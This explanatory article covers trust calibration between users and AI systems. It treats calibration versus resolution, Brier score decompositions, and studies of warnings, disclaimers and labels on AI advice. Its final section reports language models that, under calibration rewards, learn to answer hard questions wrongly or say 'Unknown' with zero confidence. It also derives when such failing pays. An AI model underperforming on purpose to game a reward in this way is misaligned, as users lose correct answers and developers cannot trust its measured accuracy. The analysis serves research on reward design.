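# Degenerate ways to satisfy a trust-calibration objective

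## What a trust-calibration objective asks for

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that answer questions, draft text or advise on decisions. A trust-calibration objective gives designers a score to optimise, which is high when users trust the system about as much as its record warrants.

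The motive for calibrating trust is that people rely on automation both too much and too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of the early research, describe pilots who failed to intervene while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The field calls relying too much misuse and relying too little disuse. Simply aiming for more trust would invite misuse and aiming for less would invite disuse, so the natural target is the right amount of trust.

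### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust, written T, is the probability a user assigns to the system being right on the current task. If a lawyer thinks there is a 90% chance that a chatbot has summarised a contract correctly, T is 0.9 for that summary. This is narrower than the usual definition. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, in which a person expects the machine to help with a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to failure. In their scheme, beliefs influence attitudes, which influence intentions and then behaviour, so a probability of success is strictly a belief that comes before trust. The narrow definition leaves out feeling but provides a number that one can check against a record of successes. It has some precedent, since one older definition that Lee and See cite ties trust to the subjective probability of future events.

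Reliance is acting on the system's output, as when the lawyer sends the summary to a client without reading the contract. Lee and See put reliance at the behavioural end of the same chain and stress that trust guides it but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on the operator's confidence in doing the job alone.

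Researchers often conflate calibrated trust with appropriate reliance. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, find no definitive measure of trust calibration in the literature and, like several earlier studies, use observed reliance as a stand-in for trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that the field measures calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often a user follows an AI's prediction. The distinction matters because a user can hold an accurate probability and gain nothing from it if it doesn't change any decision.

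Reliability, R, is the probability that the system is right on a given kind of task. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a success rate has to be calculated over a class of tasks, and its value depends on which tasks the class includes. For example, the same system can be right on 70% of all tasks, but on 90% of one kind and 50% of another.

R also requires someone who can judge what counts as a correct output. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips and injures their head. The tool answered its question correctly, but that may not have been the question the hiker most needed answered. If nobody can say what a correct output would have been, R has no clear value, and neither does the gap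 between R and any other quantity.

### The gap and four ways to close it

The goal of calibrated trust goes back to 1987 work by the human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir, which Lee and See cite. In *The More You Know*, Kraus et al. (2019) give a strict form of Muir's idea, in which the user's trust corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and actual performance, and there is no misuse or disuse. *A Theory of Decision Support System Design for User Calibration* sets a slightly different target, that a person's confidence in a decision made with the aid should equal the quality of that decision. Both definitions require a subjective quantity to equal an objective one.

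Benk and Sokol, who think the field has stretched the idea of trust calibration too far, still describe closing the gap between perceived and actual trustworthiness as the dominant framing of AI-assisted decision making. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched through more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 that tried to calibrate users' trust. Each study had to assess trust, define or vary the system's ability, and relate the two. They excluded studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but had no information on ability, since nobody could then tell whether extra trust was appropriate. The required match between trust and ability could still be quite loose. For example, a study might assume that people perceive a highly reliable system as more trustworthy than an unreliable one, but ranking two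 systems correctly is a much weaker achievement than assigning the right probability to each.

The simplest objective that captures the strict version is the distance between the two numbers:

gap = |T − R|

The objective's best value is zero, when T = R. Many formulas use the square, (T − R)², which weighs one large gap more heavily than several small ones. Either way, someone has to decide where to measure the gap. Trust is calibrated on average when a user's mean trust over all tasks equals the system's mean reliability. It is calibrated within groups when the two are equal for each kind of task separately. Calibration within groups guarantees calibration on average, but the reverse does not hold, so it matters which of the two an objective uses.

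If a user gives T = 0.8 to a system that is right on 70% of tasks, changing either number can close the gap. A system can change four things to do this.

- **The user's belief.** A warning or a display of past errors can bring T down to 0.7.
- **Its own performance.** The system can improve until it is right on 80% of tasks. Had the user's trust been too low instead, worse performance would have closed the gap just as well.
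- **The mix of tasks.** If the user brings fewer of the tasks on which the system tends to fail, the success rate on the remainder rises to 80% although the system has not improved at anything.
- **The information it gives.** The system can mark which answers are shaky, so that the user trusts some more and others less.

The last of these also changes trust by changing what the user believes, but it does so task by task, whereas a general warning can shift trust on every task at once. This task-by-task change is presumably what most people mean when they ask for calibrated trust, but the gap alone is not enough to distinguish it from the others. Benk and Sokol add that an AI may alter its users' beliefs, preferences or goals, and so shift the standard by which they judge whether it deserved their trust.

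### Calibration without resolution

The same difficulty arose earlier in weather forecasting. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days on which she says 30%. But someone deciding whether to take an umbrella today learns from her only the town's average rate of rain.

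DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster well calibrated if, for every probability x that the forecaster uses, it rains on a fraction x of the days that got that forecast. A forecaster who always predicts the long-run frequency of rain meets this definition and is, in their words, "well-calibrated but clearly useless". *Calibeating* gives a starker example, in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. Over time, a forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day.

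The second forecaster lacks resolution, which measures how much an event's frequency differs between occasions that got different forecasts. The same measure applies to trust, because a user's trust is a forecast that the system is right. For trust, resolution is how much the system's success rate differs between the tasks where the user trusts it more and those where the user trusts it less. A user who gives 0.7 to every answer from a system that is right 70% of the time has no resolution, like the forecaster with the almanac. Trust is informative, and can guide reliance, when it is higher where the system is right than where it is wrong.

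DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters by what they call refinement. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) explains it with a noisy channel. Expert A is at least as refined as expert B if adding random noise to A's predictions gives predictions with the same statistical properties as B's. Anyone choosing between the two should then prefer to hear A, whatever decision the prediction is for. The expert who always states the base rate comes last in this ordering, since every other calibrated expert is at least as refined. DeGroot's intuition is that the best of the calibrated experts are those whose predictions are hardest to guess beforehand, because there is little point in asking an expert whose answer one already knows.

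Lee and See bring the term resolution into the study of trust, with a somewhat different meaning. For them, resolution is poor when large changes in a machine's capability produce only small changes in trust. They add specificity, which is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of the machine (functional specificity) and follows changes in its capability from moment to moment (temporal specificity). A user whose trust has low specificity has one opinion of the whole system and revises it slowly. So by 2004 the literature on trust already had the terms to explain why a match between trust and capability was not enough. The one-number gap, measured on average, captures calibration but leaves out resolution and specificity.

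### The Brier score

Refinement often cannot rank two forecasters, because neither can imitate the other. A scoring rule gives each forecaster a number, so it can compare any pair. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the alternating-weather example from *Calibeating*, the forecaster who says 100% and 0% scores 0, while the one who says 50% every day scores 0.25.

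The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The proof is short. Suppose that a user states T and the system is right with probability R. With probability R the outcome is 1 and the score is (1 − T)². With probability 1 − R the outcome is 0 and the score is T². The expected score is therefore

R(1 − T)² + (1 − R)T² = T² − 2RT + R = (T − R)² + R(1 − R)

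DeGroot and Fienberg give the expected score for scoring rules in general, and this identity follows by algebra from substituting the Brier rule. The first term is the squared gap, which vanishes only at T = R. The second term does not contain T, so the user's beliefs cannot change it. The squaring matters because the plain distance |T − outcome| would have expected value R + T(1 − 2R), which falls as T rises whenever R is above one half. A user facing a system with R = 0.7 would then do best by claiming certainty.

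The second term, R(1 − R), is the variability that remains when the user knows the reliability exactly. It peaks at 0.25 when R = 0.5 and falls to zero at R = 0 and R = 1. The user cannot change this term, but a system that controls R can. An objective made of the squared gap alone omits it.

A second way of splitting the score starts from the user's trust. Group the tasks by the probability t that the user gave them, let s be the system's success rate in each group, and let m be its success rate over all tasks. Then

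Brier score = average of (t − s)² − average of (s − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first part, the calibration error, measures how far each stated probability lies from the success rate of the tasks that received it. The second, resolution, is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. The third, the base-rate uncertainty, is the score a person would get by stating the overall success rate every time. The formula follows from the identity above. Within each group the expected score is (t − s)² + s(1 − s), and the average of s(1 − s) over all the groups equals m(1 − m) minus the resolution, which is the variance of s.

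DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every proper scoring rule divides in a similar way, into a part that measures calibration and a part that measures refinement. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) draws the practical conclusion that proper scores reward both qualities, so that a better informed forecaster really does get a better score. (Forecasters, in that work and elsewhere, use "reliability" for what is here the calibration part. R is the system's success rate and has nothing to do with that usage.)

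### The running example

This example is hypothetical and does not come from a published study. A user has 100 tasks and an AI system that can attempt any of them. The system is right 90% of the time on the 50 easy tasks and 50% of the time on the 50 hard ones, so its overall success rate is 70%. "Easy" and "hard" describe the tasks' difficulty for the system; the user, working alone, is right 65% of the time on both kinds. The tasks are open-ended, so knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal the right one. The user relies on the system whenever T exceeds 0.65, because the system then seems more likely than the user to be right.

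In the first variant, the user has learned to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and her trust in the system is 0.9 for the easy ones and 0.5 for the hard ones. She relies on the system for the 50 easy tasks, and it gets 45 right. She does the hard tasks herself and gets 32.5 right on average, for a total of 77.5.

In the second variant, the user assigns 0.7 trust to every task. Average trust is exactly as accurate as before, but because 0.7 is above 0.65, the user always relies on the system. The result is 45 easy tasks and only 25 hard ones done correctly, for a total of 70. The missing 7.5 are all hard tasks, which the user would have done better alone.

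| | Trust of 0.9 on easy, 0.5 on hard | Trust of 0.7 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between average trust and average reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared gap within each kind of task | 0 | 0.04 |
| Calibration error (tasks grouped by trust) | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Tasks on which the user relies on the system | 50 | 100 |
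| Tasks that end right | 77.5 | 70 |

The average gap is the same for both users. So is the calibration error, because the second user puts all the tasks in one group and their trust matches the average success rate for that group. The Brier scores differ by 0.04. Depending on how the score is split, this difference is either resolution that the second user lacks or a squared gap of 0.2² on every task. Whoever computes the objective can measure it as a gap only if they know which tasks are easy and which are hard.

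The average gap can also be zero when a user trusts the system more on the tasks it does worse. A user who gave 0.5 to the easy tasks and 0.9 to the hard ones would still average 0.7. She would do the easy tasks herself and hand over the hard ones, and 57.5 tasks would be done correctly, fewer than the 65 she would get right without the system.

Ranking the tasks in the right order is not enough either. Suppose the user's trust is 0.71 on easy tasks and 0.69 on hard ones. Her resolution is complete in the forecasting sense, because the two levels of trust separate the two kinds of task perfectly, but poor in Lee and See's sense, because her trust barely changes when the system's capability changes a lot. Both levels are above 0.65, so she relies on the system every time and ends with 70.

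The value of resolution depends on the decision. If the user alone were right on only 45% of tasks and relied on the system whenever T exceeded 0.45, she would rely on it for every task under both original variants and end with 70 tasks right either way. By DeGroot's result, a more refined forecast is never worse to have, though it may make no difference to a given decision.

Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as the reward a human-AI team would have earned by making the best choice every time, minus the reward it did earn. If each task completed correctly earns one point and a correct answer is always available, the first user loses 22.5 points and the second loses 30. Their measure therefore captures a difference between the two users that the average gap misses. It also assigns a loss of 22.5 points to a user whose probabilities are all correct, because they define perfect calibration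 as being able to tell, in each case, whether the AI is right.

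## Warnings that lower trust in right and wrong answers alike

The easiest way to change what users believe about a system is to put a general warning next to its answers, such as a line under a chat window about possible mistakes. Because the warning is the same for every answer, it doesn't show which answers are wrong. It may still help if it prompts readers to check the answers and they can recognise bad ones. Otherwise it can only make them more likely to reject any answer, including good ones. Experiments can separate these two effects, provided they record how people respond to both right and wrong answers.

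### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, assigns each effect its own number. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who take advice from an AI. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect advice that the person follows. Both rates count only cases in which the advice contradicts the person's own first answer, since there is nothing to decide when the two agree. Two measures follow from them:

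d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and it is zero when she follows both equally often. Response bias, c, measures her general tendency to accept advice (negative c) or reject it (positive c), whatever its quality. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) solve the same relation for H and F, giving H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Raising c while d′ stays fixed therefore lowers both rates.

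Whether that helps depends on how accurate the two parties are. If the person alone is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, Berger and colleagues give the accuracy of the advised person as

accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. In the second, the person is right, the AI is wrong and she rejects its advice. In the third, she is wrong, the AI is right and she accepts its advice. Lowering F by one point therefore raises her final accuracy by p(1 − q) points, and lowering H by one point reduces it by (1 − p)q points. The two weights are equal when p = q. When the AI is more accurate than the person, rejecting good advice is the more harmful mistake.

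A hypothetical case shows the size of the effect. As in the running example, the person alone is right 65% of the time and the system 70%. Over 100 yes-or-no questions, they disagree on 44, of which the system gets 24.5 right and the person 19.5.

| | No warning | Warning that moves only the bias | Warning that moves only discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
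| Right advice followed (H) | 84% | 50% | 93% |
| Wrong advice followed (F) | 50% | 16% | 31% |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 19.5 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24.5 | 3.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 81.8 |

The warning that changes only the person's bias cuts the number of wrong answers she accepts by two thirds. The warning that doubles her ability to tell good advice from bad cuts it by less. But the bias-only warning also leaves her with fewer right answers than she would have had with no warning.

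### Three warnings on the same advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited 400 crowdworkers in the United States and kept 397 after attention checks. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two photographed jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered alone, then read advice the researchers had generated beforehand and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. For the jars, the advice had five levels, from far too low to far too high.

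A control group saw the plain advice. The second group saw the advice with a fixed disclaimer that readers should verify the information. The third saw uncertainty highlighting, with red and pink shading on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an implicit answer, which gave reasons for an option without naming it, or the steps of an estimate without the final sum, so readers had to work out the recommendation themselves.

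Bo and colleagues dropped every case in which the first answer agreed with the advice, with a tolerance of about 10% for the jars. They calculated how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer, where a low rate means under-reliance. They also calculated how often people kept their own answer when the advice would not have improved it, and a low rate there means over-reliance. Their appropriate reliance ratio divides the rate of following good advice (hits) by the rate of following bad advice (false alarms), so a ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often. Because people can move part of the way towards the advice in the jar task, the analysis was repeated there with three definitions of reliance. The table below uses the loosest, which counts any movement towards the advice. The last two columns are not in the study but are calculated from its published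 rates with the formulas above.

| Task and condition | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Logic, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Logic, implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Jars, control | 91% | 85% | 1.07 | 0.30 | −1.19 |
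| Jars, disclaimer | 91% | 78% | 1.17 | 0.57 | −1.06 |
| Jars, highlighting | 93% | 77% | 1.20 | 0.74 | −1.11 |
| Jars, implicit answer | 67% | 57% | 1.18 | 0.26 | −0.31 |

The implicit answer in the jar task is the clearest case of a change in bias alone. People followed bad advice 57% of the time, down from 85%, but their use of good advice fell almost as far, and discrimination between the two did not change. Both drops are statistically significant. Highlighting had a similar effect on the logic questions. It significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but the use of right advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, though the study was too small to rule out chance for that second drop. Unlike a general warning, highlighting marks particular words, but a language model's uncertainty about a word can have little to do with whether its conclusion is right. The shading seems to have worked mostly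 as a general signal of doubt.

The disclaimer on the logic questions is the exception. People followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, and the improvement in the ratio is significant (p = .04). Since the disclaimer's text never changed, any gain in discrimination must have come from readers looking harder at the answers. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt habitual reliance. This is the study's best result for a general warning, but it is the only significant one among twelve comparisons of the ratio, and it did not recur with the jars. Under the middle definition of reliance, which requires a person to move more than halfway to the advice, the disclaimer lowered the use of good advice from 80% to 74% and of bad advice from 61% to 53%, leaving d′ within 0.01 of the control group's. The researchers also expect a fixed disclaimer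 to lose its effect as people get used to it.

The ratio can rise even when only the bias has moved. In the hypothetical table above, it is 1.7 without a warning, 3.2 after the warning that shifts only the bias, and 3.0 after the one that doubles discrimination. A designer who maximised the ratio would choose the wrong warning, even though it accounts for both kinds of mistake. It is safer to report the two rates separately, as Bo and colleagues also do.

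None of the three interventions significantly changed people's final accuracy on the logic questions. Across all conditions, accuracy rose from 36.0% without advice to 46.1% with it. Always choosing correctly between their own answer and the advice would have given 62.1%. Participants' impressions were a poor guide to these results. Their confidence on the logic questions rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, but it was the only intervention to lower ratings of the advice's accuracy, its helpfulness and the confidence it gave.

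### Instructions, labels and disclaimers

Peters and Scharlau, psychologists at Paderborn University, gave their warning once, before the advised task began. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to infer, while others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The researchers made up the advice, which let them control its accuracy. It was right about 90% of the time in the first and last parts of the session, and fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in between. One group heard that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use it. The other group also heard that human intuition was a useful indicator of errors, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

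The cautioned group followed 85.1% of the right advice and 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% in the other group. These rates include cases where the participant would have agreed anyway. If the caution had any effect on them, it was a very slight shift towards rejecting advice. Peters and Scharlau also used d′ to measure how well people told the two image categories apart. Right advice improved d′ slightly less in the cautioned group (by 1.4, against 1.5), a statistically credible difference, while wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. In a summary from TRR 318, the research programme that includes the study, Peters says the instruction had "hardly any impact on the use of advice given by AI". The comparison group had also heard about possible errors, so the experiment compares a strong warning with a mild one and might have found a larger effect against no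 warning at all.

A warning can also lower people's ratings of a system without changing their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users. In a preregistered experiment, 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

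The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 of a standard deviation and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. But they had little or no effect on how convinced participants were that they had been in the right, or on how willing they were to repair the relationship. The estimates for these outcomes lie between 0.01 and 0.09 of a standard deviation, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't quite prove that the warnings had no effect, because the researchers had decided in advance to count an effect as negligible only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15, and for the explicit warnings they could do so in just one of four comparisons. Still, the banner accurately described what the chatbot did, and the fall in stated trust gave participants little or no protection from it.

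Some readers may even trust a system more because of a warning. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts on finance, medicine and AI, with and without disclaimers. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5, and the disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. In open answers, some respondents described the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one became more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. This is weak evidence that a warning can raise trust as well as lower it, since it comes from a small exploratory survey of mostly highly educated people. The influence ratings are especially hard to interpret, because respondents rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts without one.

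In one experiment, 433 participants read eight science posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Four posts were accurate and four were misleading, and some, chosen at random, carried a red label identifying them as AI-generated. The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of misleading ones. One possible explanation is that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, and with coldness, which makes a careful explanation less convincing. The label identified the source of a post rather than warning about errors, and the experiment covered only eight posts on two health topics. If the pattern holds, though, it is worse than a shift in bias, because readers' trust becomes less informative. Average trust could still change little, since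 the two effects partly cancel.

### Targets that a general warning meets

In the running example, suppose a warning lowers the user's trust to 0.5 on every task. This is accurate for the hard tasks and 0.4 too low for the easy ones. Since 0.5 is below her threshold of 0.65 for relying on the system, she does all 100 tasks herself and gets 65 right, compared with 70 when her trust was 0.7 everywhere and 77.5 when she could tell easy tasks from hard ones.

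The warning fully meets several targets that a designer might plausibly set. One is a one-sided penalty on over-trust, equal to the amount by which T exceeds R on each kind of task and zero when T is too low. The warned user incurs no penalty, while the user who trusts the system at 0.7 incurs 0.2 on every hard task. Another target is to reduce the number of wrong answers accepted from the system, which falls from 30 to zero. A third is a lower score on a trust questionnaire, which a designer might choose if earlier research found that people trusted the system too much. In each case the designer could report a success even though the user gets five fewer tasks right than before.

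The two-sided gap detects this case, since average trust is now 0.2 below average reliability. But it misses the problem when trust starts higher. If a user's trust is 0.9 on every task, her average trust is 0.2 above average reliability, and a warning that lowers her trust to 0.7 on every task closes the gap. She still relies on every answer and gets 70 tasks right, as before. The sycophancy labels may have had a similar effect, lowering trust too little to change any decision.

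A user who discriminates well can lose the most. If her trust is 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, a general warning that takes off 0.1 doesn't change her choices. One that takes off 0.3 puts both levels below her threshold, and she gets 65 tasks right instead of 77.5, although she still ranks the tasks correctly. A system that failed on purpose could lower her trust in the same way, and the failures themselves would do further harm.

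### The case for lowering trust anyway

The usual defence of general warnings is that trusting a wrong answer is worse than ignoring a right one. Bo and colleagues point out that errors from over-reliance in medicine or law may cause extreme damage if nobody checks them, whereas a patient who ignores a good answer from a chatbot can often still ask a doctor. Counting only correctly completed tasks misses this difference in harm.

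Suppose that in the running example the user loses L points for each wrong answer she accepts from the system, while her own mistakes carry no penalty beyond the missed task. With trust of 0.7 everywhere, she earns 70 − 30L. If a warning leads her to accept nothing, she earns 65. The warning therefore raises her score once L exceeds the modest penalty of one sixth. At L = 1, she scores 40 without the warning and 65 with it. The defence is correct in this case, and a designer who cannot help users tell good answers from bad may be right to discourage reliance altogether.

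But the user who can tell the tasks apart earns 77.5 − 5L, which is 72.5 when L = 1, and she stays ahead of the warned user until L reaches 2.5. The defence also confuses how likely the system is to be right with how likely it must be before a user should rely on it. If errors cause large losses, users should demand a higher probability before relying on the system, but they don't need to believe it is worse than it is. With L = 1, relying is worthwhile only when T exceeds 0.825. A user who gives 0.7 to every task and knows the loss from an error would then do everything herself and earn 65, with no change in her trust. A user whose trust is 0.9 on easy tasks would continue to rely on the system for those. Telling people how much they lose from an error therefore serves the same purpose as a warning that makes them underestimate the system, and it does less harm to those who know when the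 system is good. In practice, people may not adjust their thresholds so neatly, which is probably the best remaining argument for a blunt warning.

A second defence is that trust often starts far too high. If the system is worse than the user on every kind of task, she needs a shift in bias, and the formula from Berger and colleagues implies the same when the person is more accurate than the AI. Lower trust may also prompt people to look more closely. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes research in which trust and distrust towards the same system coexist, and suggests that this may be typical of someone who understands both its possibilities and limitations. Such a person uses the system and checks it. A single probability T cannot represent that state, because it records only her estimate of success and not whether she checks.

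There is some good evidence that a warning can encourage checking. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were wrong on every sample with 40% dark cells and right on all the others, so 16.7% were wrong overall. Students who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the misleading samples, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those given no information. The groups did about equally well on the samples where the AI was right. The warned group's advantage over the uninformed group was statistically clear only in the second half of the advised trials, but it reflects better discrimination between right and wrong recommendations,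 which a general drop in trust would not produce.

Afterwards, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22.3% on average, and those warned of errors estimated it at 27.3%. The uninformed students were closer to the true rate, but the AI misled them most often. An objective based on average calibration would have favoured the group that made worse decisions.

Participants' ability to check the answer themselves seems to have made the difference. The researchers had trained them on the rule and excluded anyone who could not apply it, so they could spot a wrong recommendation by looking briefly at the image. Few people who ask a chatbot about a contract or a symptom can check the answer that easily. Even here the protection was partial, since in a third experiment people with AI support made more errors than people without it.

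People's initial trust in AI can be too low as well as too high. In the jar task, Bo and colleagues' control group moved towards bad advice 85% of the time. Berger and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. In one dataset, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, little better than chance, while the model was right 87% of the time. They lost accuracy by taking too little of its advice, and a warning that made them more sceptical would have lowered their accuracy further.

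## Language models that answer wrongly so that their confidence is accurate

A warning can close the gap between trust and reliability by changing the user's trust, but a system can also close it by getting worse until it is as unreliable as the user thinks. The Brier score doesn't prevent this. If T is the user's trust and R is the system's reliability, the expected score is (T − R)² + R(1 − R). This is zero when the system is always right or always wrong and the user knows which, and being always wrong is much easier.

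Experiments with language models show that training can produce this solution. In these experiments, the model answers a question and states its confidence in the answer. This stated confidence is used in place of T, but the two are equal only if users believe what the model tells them.

### Rewards for answers and for confidence

The experiments use reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This makes models more accurate, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

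Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured what this does to confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, to answer questions about a set of text passages. With the simple reward it reached 63.0% accuracy, but its expected calibration error was 0.37. This measure is like the calibration part of the Brier score, but it sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. The model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These results are a good reason to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers.

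Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared many reward functions for training a model to state its confidence accurately. A model that states confidence c gets a reward f(c) if its answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, which they trained separately on four sets of questions. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require reasoning over several source texts, and HotpotQA-Modified removes two of those texts at random, so the model sometimes has to answer without the text it needs. Results were largely similar for Qwen 3 (4B), which they trained on two of the sets, and Google's Gemma 4 (E2B), which they trained on one.

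The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 under six of their rewards. Each row is a separately trained model.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | medium | hard | BigMath: easy | hard | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 95.4% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Minus the Brier score, no reward for correctness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.03% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
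| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 95.3% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 93.9% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 times the log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 95.0% | 31.4% | 53.3% |

In the second row, a model that can learn to solve 95.4% of the easy BigMath problems solved 0.03% of them when the Brier score was its only reward. Tan and colleagues use the term confidence reward hacking for any case where a model gets more reward by answering wrongly, because its confidence is then easier to get right. By the end of training, a model that hacked its reward this way might answer "Unknown" and state a confidence of 0. This requires no intention to deceive, since training made such outputs more common because they got more reward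 than honest attempts.

Compared with training on correctness alone, doubling the weight of the Brier score relative to correctness lowered accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified by 10 points on easy questions, 19 on medium ones and 11 on hard ones. The proportional loss was largest on hard questions, where the model trained on correctness alone had fewer right answers to lose. Right answers fell by 54% on hard questions, 45% on medium ones and 16% on easy ones. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model selectively answers harder problems incorrectly.

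When a model answers only some questions wrongly to make its confidence accurate, the failure is harder to notice than if it did so on every question. Overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves on the remaining questions, so a developer who watches only the average would see nothing wrong.

### When failing pays

Suppose the model has probability p of answering a question correctly if it does its best. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the squared error of its stated confidence c. From the formula for the expected Brier score, the expected reward is

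p − k[(c − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The model does best by stating c = p, so the confidence part works as intended. That leaves

best expected reward = p − kp(1 − p) = (1 − k)p + kp²

The best expected reward should rise with p, so that a more capable model always earns more. Its slope, 1 − k + 2kp, is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. The reward therefore rises with p everywhere only if k is at most 1.

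Let k be the weight on calibration, and suppose a model answers correctly with probability p and reports p as its confidence. Its expected reward is p² at k = 1. At k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which falls as p rises to one quarter and stays negative until p reaches one half. A model that gives a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so at k = 2 it earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever p is below one half. For any k above 1, the break-even point is p = (k − 1)/k, which approaches 1 as k grows.

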